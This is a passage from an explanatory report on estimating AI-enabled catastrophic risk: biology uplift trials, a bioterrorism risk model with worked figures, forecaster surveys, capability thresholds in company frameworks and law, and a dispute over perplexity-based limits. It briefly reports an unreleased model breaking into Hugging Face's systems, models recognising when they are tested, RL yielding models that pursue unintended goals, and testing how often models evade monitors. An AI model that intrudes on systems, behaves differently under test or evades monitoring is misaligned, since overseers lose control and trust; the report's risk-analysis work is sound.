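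The evidence on experts comes from written work. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic found biologists with PhDs worked much faster with its models and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than those who had only the internet, but every plan still contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. Righetti agrees that trials with experts are essential but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define in research that nobody has done before, and the work needs closer oversight. Torres adds that researchers don't yet know whether AI is most helpful to experienced biologists or to people who are especially good at using AI.

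The volunteers also differed from people who want to cause harm. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing. They couldn't ask anyone for help or study the tasks at home, and they had at most 156 hours. A determined attacker could spend years or recruit a partner. But the organisers provided the laboratory and divided the work into separate, simplified tasks, while an attacker would have to arrange everything in secret and make all the parts work together.

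Most of these differences would change how often people succeed both with and without AI, but their effect on the ratio is harder to guess. A chatbot might be especially useful to someone who also has to plan and equip a laboratory, but it might be nearly useless if that person's main problem is money. Righetti says nobody knows yet whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

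Removing the filters may have mattered less than one would expect. In the online study, about 90 percent of participants with access to models gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards. However, they were answering test questions, and developers may more reliably block requests for help with an actual attack.

### Making uplift a standard measure

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that developers should measure uplift as routinely as they now report benchmark scores. Red-team exercises usually end when a model produces something dangerous. The testers don't learn whether a person could have used the output, or could have found the same thing with a search engine. To answer both questions, Vaccaro and colleagues would compare people alone, the model alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is:

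*uplift ratio = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it*

A ratio is easy to compare across studies, but it doesn't show the success rate without AI. A rise from 1 to 5 successes per 10,000 people and a rise from 10 to 50 percent both give a ratio of 5. Estimating harm requires the difference, which is a thousand times larger in the second case. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, one lucky success in the group with AI could trigger that warning.

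Existing studies don't provide a good basis for a standard. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of whether models help people with harmful tasks, eight of them about chemical, biological or similar weapons. Where the developers or researchers gave enough information to calculate a ratio, it ranged from 0.94 to 2.5. Four of the evaluations don't state how many people took part, and none of the others had more than 100 participants. Nearly all tested written plans and answers. Earlier hands-on laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, according to Hong and colleagues.

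Researchers also can't test the most dangerous tasks directly. Making parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Hindustan Times. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating how similar tasks are and checking whether uplift on one predicts uplift on others like it. Researchers could do this with harmless tasks. They would still have to assume that the results apply to dangerous tasks, much as toxicologists assume that a result in mice applies to people.

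To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

*predicted uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …*

Each β is a slope that researchers would estimate from past trials. Developers would then need a new trial only for spot checks or when the predicted uplift exceeded a set limit. Well-estimated slopes would give analysts a measured link between capability evaluations and what people achieve. SaferAI had to rely on expert judgement for that link.

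Estimating those slopes requires trials of many models, and biology has only one large laboratory trial. Researchers could speed this up by testing an old, a current and a new model in the same trial. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited participants. But each model would need its own group, and the groups would have to be much larger than 77 people if only one person in 17 finishes the core tasks.

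## From a trial result to the expected deaths from an epidemic

If a future trial finds that AI models enable many more novices to do the laboratory work, an analyst estimating the expected deaths would also need to know how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them would make mistakes that ended the attempt or be stopped by the authorities, and how far the disease would spread. Nobody has ever caused an epidemic this way, so there are no past cases to count.

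Luca Righetti made an estimate before Active Site's trial results came out. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the non-profit research institute GovAI, covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. States, larger groups and other weapons would need separate models.

### Six factors and where they come from

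The model multiplies six factors for each of three types of people and adds up the results:

*expected deaths per year = people × share able × share not stopped × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic*

An epidemic here means at least 10,000 deaths. These are the central values without help from advanced AI:

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
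| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Not caught or otherwise stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The headcounts have the best evidence. To estimate the number of science graduates, Righetti multiplies 435,000 American degrees a year by 25 years, by 0.6 to count only those with enough money, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. This gives about 23 million, which Righetti rounds to 20 million.

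Some experts told Righetti that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others said that most novices could succeed. Righetti also drew on a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The median answers imply that about 11 percent of PhDs and 1 percent of graduates would succeed.

Those percentages depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti concluded that about half of people drop out each time the required effort doubles, based on past terrorist plots and, as a rough check, diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. By the survey's figures, 63 percent of successful graduates would have persisted for at least a year. A model would therefore need to speed up the work a great deal to help the many who give up sooner.

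Estimates of the share who aren't stopped vary widely between comparison groups. Two of 32 post-war plots against US presidents at least injured the target, while 18 of 23 famous heists succeeded. In a database of individuals who tried to obtain biological weapons, 10 of 48 succeeded. Righetti starts from about 20 percent for ordinary novices and raises it, because the few who can do the laboratory work are probably more capable in other ways too. The report's text gives the raised figure as 50 percent, but its tables use 26 or 33 percent.

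The number of people who would try is the hardest to estimate. Righetti found about two comparable cases among science graduates in 30 years of public records, or 0.01 per million people a year. If such attempts are as common as known plots by Americans against their president, the rate is 0.1 per million. The main table's figure for graduates, 0.03 per million, lies between the two, but an appendix that averages two methods gives 0.001 per million, about thirty times lower.

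Righetti doesn't discuss it, but the main table's rates also imply that if people without the necessary skills try as often as people with them, there would be two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, nearly all of them failures. Public records show far fewer, though they miss many. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of people in the United States who set out to use the poison ricin is more than thirty times the official count.

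Righetti bases the chance of an epidemic mainly on private conversations with experts, and withholds the details for security reasons. The estimate puts the chance that any known virus would be suitable at 40 percent, the chance that the attacker picks such a virus at 50 percent, and the chance that it then spreads at 80 percent. The product is 16 percent, which Righetti rounds up to 20. Survey respondents had split into two camps on whether any known virus would be suitable, so Righetti gave their answers little weight.

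Deaths per epidemic come from natural epidemics since 1600, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

### Working the baseline by hand

Readers who want to check the result should be careful with the third row. The report's own tables label it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which would mean that PhDs fail twice as often as graduates. The detailed calculation uses the same figures as success rates, and Righetti argues that PhDs should do better at this stage. With success rates, the expected number of attacks per year is:

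*PhDs: 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3 per million = 0.0060*

*Graduates: 20 million × 0.01 × 0.33 × 0.03 per million = 0.0020*

*Others: 200 million × 0.001 × 0.33 × 0.01 per million = 0.0007*

That makes 0.0087 attacks a year, or one every 115 years. One in five attacks causes an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.17 percent. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the expected toll is about 4,300 deaths a year.

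Taking the label literally would give almost the same total, but PhDs would account for 36 percent of it instead of 70 percent. The mistake would matter to anyone deciding whose access to AI models to worry about.

Righetti's published results come from a Monte Carlo simulation, the method SaferAI used for cybercrime. The median probability is 0.15 percent, close to the hand calculation, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. But the median for expected deaths is only 2,000, with a range from 146 to 35,000.

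The hand calculation gives twice as many deaths because 2.5 million is an average, and a few enormous epidemics raise it. Suppose an epidemic has a 50 percent chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40 percent chance of killing 100,000 and a 10 percent chance of killing 10 million. The average is just over a million deaths, although nine in ten such epidemics kill 100,000 people or fewer. In Righetti's model, the middle value for deaths is about 1 million. Using that instead of 2.5 million gives about 1,700 deaths a year, close to the simulated median.

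The same thing happens with the number of capable people. Righetti's detailed table lists 22,000 PhDs, 100,000 graduates and 49,000 others who could make a virus without being stopped. These add up to 171,000, but the table gives a total of 89,000. The first three numbers appear to be averages and the total is a median.

"Expected deaths" means the average over all possibilities, including the unlikely catastrophic ones. If the simulated values follow a lognormal curve, the skewed shape that Righetti assumes for most factors, their average is about four times their median. The baseline would then be about 8,000 deaths a year instead of 2,000.

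### What ten percentage points add

Righetti's main scenario assumes two test results. In a three-month trial, AI models raise the share of science graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points. In a separate exercise, graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. The scenario also assumes that developers have not yet added safeguards in response.

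In the simulation, the number of capable people then rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent (range 0.15 to 13 percent). Expected deaths per year rise from 2,000 to 14,000 (range 1,200 to 305,000). At $8.75 million per death, the 12,000 added deaths amount to a loss of about $100 billion a year, which Righetti compares with OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

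Only part of that increase follows from the trial result. Righetti also assumes that models would help the other two groups, and that better odds of success would lead more people to try. The next table shows the effect of making these changes one after another, using central values as in the hand calculation.

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17% |
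| Able graduates rise from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| Able PhDs rise from 20% to 40% | 0.69% |
| Able others rise from 0.1% to 1% | 0.81% |
| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.38% |

The trial result alone multiplies the risk by a little over three. The other assumptions more than double it again, and the largest concerns motivation, which a laboratory trial can't measure. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths a year are fewer than 10,000 if only graduates' ability rises to 10 percent, fewer than 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one per million, and more than 100,000 if both rise.

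The planning exercise doesn't change any number in the table. With eleven times as many capable graduates, the average one would be less exceptional and more likely to be caught. Righetti assumes that AI help with planning roughly cancels this out.

The step from the trial to the first factor also favors a high estimate. Participants would be paid to succeed and would have three months to do it, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of people who put in one month of effort would put in three. If the models add 10 percentage points only among those who last that long, the share of all graduates who are able rises to about 4 percent, not 11. The final probability in the table would then be about 0.8 percent. Good advice could plausibly keep people from giving up, which would make the probability higher.

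The 2025 trial gives much smaller numbers. If graduates' ability rises by a factor of 1.32, the trial's best estimate for the core tasks, and everything else stays the same, the yearly probability rises from 0.17 to 0.19 percent. Across the trial's uncertainty range, the new probability runs from 0.16 to 0.23 percent. These figures assume that the ratio for the simplified tasks also holds for the real task.

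### Eleven reviewers

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to put their own numbers into the model. They were advised to spend about five hours on the task, and could override the model's output if they disagreed with it. To help them estimate tiny probabilities, Righetti supplied comparisons such as the yearly chance of being struck by lightning, about one in a million.

The reviewers' median probability rose from 0.1 percent in the baseline to 0.6 percent in the main scenario, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. GovAI's web summary lists 0.1 percent, 0.6 percent and about 10,000 deaths as Righetti's own conclusion, but the full report gives the probabilities as 0.15 and 1.0 percent.

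This is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning before they gave their own. Even so, some of their ranges for the same factor didn't overlap. Combining their answers also produced an odd result, with the six experts' median probability tripling from 0.2 to 0.6 percent while median deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. The medians needn't be consistent with each other, because the middle answer to each question may come from a different person.

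The reviewers' comments are more informative than their medians. Several thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to become terrorists, while others thought the opposite. One considered raising the share who would try in the AI scenario but decided it was too speculative. That choice alone accounts for the difference between 0.81 and 1.38 percent in the hand calculation. Another found the multiplication confusing and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

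### A dose-response curve made of opinion

Forecasters can also skip the chain of factors and say directly how a trial result would change their estimate of the risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside Active Site's trial. In the survey, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

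The survey then asked about a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 5 percent of the participants with access to models completed the core tasks, the median forecaster put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3 percent. The median forecast rose to 0.7 percent at 25 percent success and 1.3 percent at 50 percent.

This amounts to a dose-response curve with a trial result as the dose and an opinion about risk as the response. The three points lie almost on a straight line, the shape that radiation regulators assume by default. Each percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk. If every outbreak killed 100,000 people, the effect factor would be 20 expected deaths a year per percentage point of success.

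Extending the line to zero success leaves a risk of about 0.2 percent. So the forecasters apparently think that most of today's risk comes from laboratory accidents, states and trained biologists, not from novices using chatbots.

Righetti's curve is about four times as steep: a 10-percentage-point gain in the trial adds 0.85 points of risk, compared with about 0.2 here. Some of the gap arises because the two estimates address different questions. Righetti counts epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths, and the trial in that scenario tests a complete and harder task, so a 10-point gain in it means more. The scenario also includes help with planning.

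Before the results came out, the forecasters had also predicted what the trial would find:

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, mainly because they overestimated novices in general. But their two medians imply that models would multiply success by 1.3, the closest of any group to the trial's best estimate of 1.32. The superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2, and those of the whole sample imply more than 2. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

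Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. The median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it.

That is a small change for such a large surprise. On the forecasters' curve, going from 27 percent success to 5 percent should cut the risk by more than half. Yet their original estimate, made when they expected 27 percent, was already as low as the curve's value for 5 percent. Differences between medians may explain part of the mismatch. People may also react more strongly to a hypothetical result than to a real one. And a disappointing result for 2025 models need not be a good guide to 2028, although the forecasters expected only 7 percent success in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030.

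*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, an earlier survey that also supplied some of Righetti's inputs, used benchmark scores as part of the dose. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The laboratory trial is a reason to distrust a dose-response slope that relies on written tests.

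### Whether such numbers inform or mislead

Before the trial, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that the evidence didn't support popular fears about AI and biological attacks. They knew of no study that connected better access to information with the later steps of an attack, and they called for analysis of the whole chain. Righetti's model covers the whole chain, but it uses judgement to fill most of the gaps that Peppin and colleagues complained about. A sceptic can fairly say that multiplying six uncertain numbers makes guesses look like a measurement.

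The ranges support the sceptic. In the main scenario, the top of the range is 85 times the bottom for the yearly probability and about 250 times the bottom for deaths. The baseline and scenario ranges also mostly overlap. However, the ratio between the baseline and scenario estimates is more reliable than either estimate alone. If ten times as many people would try as Righetti assumes, both probabilities rise about tenfold and their ratio stays the same. The ratio is still uncertain, because it depends on how much AI changes people's willingness to try.

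Nobody can check the final number against events. The chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind is 98.5 percent if the yearly probability is 0.15 percent, and 90 percent if it is 1 percent. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower yearly probability, and AI models would have changed many times by then.

Researchers can check individual factors, but so far they have checked only one. The median forecaster's prediction for novices with models was five times too high. There is no reason to expect better guesses about how many people would attempt mass murder, a number that is harder to observe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists checking such estimates against reality as a key unsolved problem. The workshop's participants also left open whether superforecasters can judge how much a given AI capability would help with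 a step in a cyberattack. The trial is some evidence that they can, but it is a single trial in a different field.

The estimates without more capable AI are 0.15 percent from Righetti, 0.1 percent from the eleven reviewers, and 0.3 percent from each of the two Forecasting Research Institute surveys. These estimates are similar but not independent. Righetti used the earlier survey to set several factors, and the institute recommended the five superforecasters because they had given good answers in it. The questions also differ. Righetti leaves out accidents and state programmes, which the 2028 question includes, but counts much smaller epidemics. Similar answers to different questions may mean only that people choose a fraction of a percent when they think something is very unlikely but not impossible.

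The forecasters in the later survey also moved closer together after they saw the trial result and one another's answers. Parry and colleagues describe this as greater consensus, but people can converge on a wrong number. Who takes part matters as well. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

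The best argument for publishing the numbers is that developers, like chemical regulators, have to decide anyway, and critics of Righetti's model at least have to say which factor they would change. Someone who thinks AI won't lead more people to try to cause an epidemic can leave the number of people who try unchanged and see the resulting estimate.

It also shows which evidence would be most useful. PhDs account for about 70 percent of the baseline risk in the hand calculation but are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model. If AI models doubled the share of PhDs who could make a virus and helped nobody else, the yearly probability would rise from 0.17 to 0.29 percent. The only large laboratory trial, however, tested novices. Righetti suggests that government agencies could narrow the range for the share of people who would try, using information they don't publish, such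 as records of plots they stopped early.

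## Capability thresholds in company frameworks and law

Developers deciding whether to release a model can't wait for estimates like Righetti's to become more precise. Most therefore rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards regardless of how much harm anyone expects. They specify in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without extra protection, test each new model for them, and use the results to make decisions about training and release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model able to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

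### How a test result triggers safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts from a definition of severe harm, which is harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023, gave the same dollar figure but no number of deaths.

The definition helps OpenAI choose which abilities to track. According to The Decoder, the risk from an ability has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. Testers then compare each model with written descriptions of two levels, High and Critical, so nobody has to estimate harm again. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected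 targets, with little or no human guidance.

OpenAI applied this rule in August 2026 to Astra, a model it had not yet released. Astra did well enough on early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, so even before testing was finished, it paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for tightening safeguards that month, a security incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path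 to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold.

OpenAI could do all this without estimating how many attacks Astra would lead to or how much damage they would do. "Cannot rule out" is a default assumption, like radiation regulators' assumption that risk falls in a straight line to zero as the dose does. Under it, the company is to assume the danger exists until tests show otherwise.

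Companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves. OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reports that the company later said it would release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. One argument for this exception is that a second model may add little harm if attackers can already use an equally capable one. That depends on whether the rival's model is as easy to misuse, which a capability test doesn't measure.

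*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes Anthropic's 2023 policy as a list of capabilities with safety measures attached to each, much like OpenAI's. Google promised in 2018 to proceed with a risky application only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. This is a limit on risk, though a very vague one, as Koessler and colleagues point out. It takes benefits into account, which a capability threshold doesn't, but outsiders can't tell from a test result whether Google has kept its promise.

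### Laws that name a number of deaths

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI does. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the law requires developers to assess "catastrophic risks", meaning those that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their assessments and safeguards. If OpenAI's "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, its threshold is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for damage.

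The death and damage thresholds in each definition also represent different amounts of harm. At the $10 million per death that air pollution analysts use, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million in damage, half of California's damage threshold, and 2,000 deaths are equivalent to $20 billion, a tenth of OpenAI's damage threshold.

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate and model "systemic risks" with "state of the art" methods. The Code doesn't put a number on the harm or define these methods, and specialists don't agree on which methods qualify. One developer could use SaferAI's risk models and another a short written scenario, and both could claim to comply.

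None of these rules gives a probability, although risk depends on both the severity of a harm and its likelihood. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under such laws, includes "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm without giving a figure for "material". Koessler and colleagues cite two older industries whose regulators do give one:

| Rule | Harm | Probability allowed |
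|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Not stated |
| EU Code of Practice | "Systemic risk" | Not stated |
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |

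The missing probability threshold matters most for rare disasters. An engineered epidemic could easily kill more than 50 people, so whether a model poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53 depends on how likely the epidemic must be for the risk to count.

California and the EU also both use the amount of computation in training to decide which models to regulate. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶. Koessler and colleagues considered computation a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommended it only as a first filter. It may no longer work well even for that. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the Hugging Face incident also fell outside regulation because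 of reliance on this threshold. Anthropic supported SB 53 but has recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

### Limits on capability or limits on risk

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They did not specify whether to define these thresholds by what a model can do or by how much harm it is likely to cause. Koessler and colleagues discussed that choice a month later. In their example of a risk threshold, a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

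They consider risk thresholds better founded than capability thresholds. If a company only limits capabilities, nobody knows whether it keeps risk at an acceptable level, or whether it spends too much on one danger and too little on another. A risk limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide after the tests that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and leaves the company free to choose different safeguards as technology changes.

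The main objection to risk limits is that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. A company that has to stay under a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates, and a guess about how many people would attempt an attack is easier to adjust than a test score. But developers can manipulate capability tests too, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise similar to one US nuclear regulators already use. Regulators or companies first decide how much risk to accept. They then use a risk model to work out which capability would push risk above that limit, and set the threshold there. The risk estimate informs the threshold but doesn't settle it alone, and developers mostly test for the capability.

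In biology, for example, suppose a regulator lets a model add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a human-caused outbreak. On the curve that forecasters gave alongside Active Site's trial, a model would reach this limit if it enabled about 5 more novices in 100 to finish the core tasks. On Righetti's steeper curve, it would reach the limit with just over 1 more in 100. Among the 77 people who had models in Active Site's trial, that is about four extra people on the first curve and one on the second. A trial of that size couldn't reliably show whether a model had crossed either threshold.

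Limits from other industries may also mean something different for AI. In Righetti's main scenario, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about 1.5 per million people worldwide. A British nuclear plant that posed that risk to each of its neighbours would be just above the "broadly acceptable" level and far below the "unacceptable" one. But a plant mainly endangers the people near it, while an epidemic could reach everyone, so the same limit on each person's risk permits far more deaths when it covers the whole world.

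### Two kinds of risk model

Since 2024, SaferAI and Righetti have published full chains from capability to harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues, compares SaferAI's scenario method with an approach that Jackson and others proposed for setting thresholds. The paper also draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

Jackson's approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities affect which others. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that affect it. The network can represent a shared cause, such as weak defences, that makes several steps of an attack easier.

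Take the invented firms from the section on cybercrime, half with weak defences (80 percent success at each stage) and half with strong ones (40 percent). If an attacker gets through three stages, the firm's defences are probably weak:

*P(weak) = (0.5 × 0.8³) / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.4³) = 0.89*

The fourth stage then has a 76 percent chance of success, while an analyst who treated the stages as independent would still estimate 60 percent. Analysts can use the same rule to update the network when they get new benchmark scores or incident reports.

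SaferAI's models estimate damage in dollars per year. A Bayesian network for thresholds estimates the probability that harm exceeds a set limit, which a regulator could use to trigger an audit or a pause. The network can also include defenders, whom SaferAI left out. But a standard network can't contain loops, so it can't represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. Its probability tables also grow quickly. A quantity that depends on ten others, each with two possible values, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to supply most of them.

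Participants at the workshop largely agreed that the field will need several risk models. Scenario models are better for finding the step where a safeguard would help most, and networks are suited to deciding whether an AI model has crossed a limit. If different risk models rank the safeguards in the same order, that is good evidence for the ranking even when their estimates of total harm differ widely, though the evidence is weaker if the models rely on the same few experts.

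Independence remains a problem for both methods. The number of possible links between factors grows much faster than the number of factors:

*pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2*

A risk model with five factors has 10 pairs of factors that could be linked, and one with ten factors has 45. SaferAI's ransomware model has 12 factors and therefore 66 pairs. Most current risk models assume that none of these pairs are linked. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software will probably be good at hiding it too. But SaferAI's doubt about poorly estimated links applies to each link that analysts add.

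Setting a threshold also requires an estimate of harm that is unlikely to be too low. Scenario models tend to underestimate harm because they leave out most of the ways it could happen. SaferAI modelled nine of 560 possible combinations, so comparing the sum of its nine totals with California's $1 billion would probably count only part of the risk.

As with Righetti's estimate, analysts can't check models of AI catastrophes against past events, and the purpose of the models is to prevent such events. The workshop's participants suggested some partial checks. One is to vary each input and see how much the result changes, which shows where a bad guess would matter most. Another is to see whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. A model could pass both checks and still be wrong, for example because it leaves out how defenders respond.

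As criminals use AI for more of their work, analysts will have fewer attacks without AI to use as a baseline. They may have to measure uplift through trials with volunteers, as in biology. Simulated experts, which SaferAI used for eight of its nine scenarios, cost less, but this method relies on AI models to judge how dangerous AI models are.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit on capability in general instead of a list of dangerous abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested a measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It is based on how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning:

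*log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)*

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measures it on its own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of 37 percent, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms. The model that began solving open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47 percent. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50 percent, but does not know which ones.

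That uncertainty is the best argument for a general measure, because a company can't write a threshold for an ability that nobody has foreseen. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a score, combined with other measurements, and not exceed it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no initial limit or date.

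Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the biggest being that it doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores that Kaplan compared. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

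| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi finds little difference on the same measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Pachocki had already acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving the score, and that scores from different developers are hard to compare because the developers use different data.

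Kaplan also considers loss easy to game. Developers could change training so that a model's loss looks worse but its capability stays the same, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). They would lose almost nothing by doing this. A limit on pretraining might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue unintended goals. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents.

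If companies respond to a limit by training smaller models more heavily, they may get worse behaviour for the same ability. Some of Anthropic's own test results support that concern. Its larger recent models scored better on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better), according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan cautions that models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

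Kaplan would track the capability index, how well models evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures could accompany a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Even a waiting period requires a measure of capability to decide which models it covers.

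Neither perplexity nor the capability index has a known relation to harm. Nobody can say how many more people o3 would injure than GPT-4o because its index is 22 points higher, or how much damage a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would cause. Pachocki's limit, however, depends on whether people can still monitor a model. Developers could measure that by testing how often models at different levels of loss evade a monitor. If evasion rises steeply below a certain loss, that would be a reason to put the limit there. If evasion depends mainly on reinforcement learning, Kaplan's objection would be much stronger.

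### Who estimates and who decides

The Red Book separates risk estimates from decisions. This guards against assessors choosing default assumptions to reach the decision they know the agency wants. It also lets the public see which part of a rule rests on evidence and which on a judgement about acceptable risk.

An AI company may train a model, choose its tests, decide whether it has crossed a threshold and profit from its release. OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra's cybersecurity abilities before release, and Kaplan's auditors would serve a similar purpose. Koessler and colleagues go further and regard regulators as the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

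Unlike separation, a capability threshold partly answers Ralph Nader's objection about delay, because a company can act before anyone has estimated the harm. OpenAI, for example, held back work on Astra while its tests were still incomplete.

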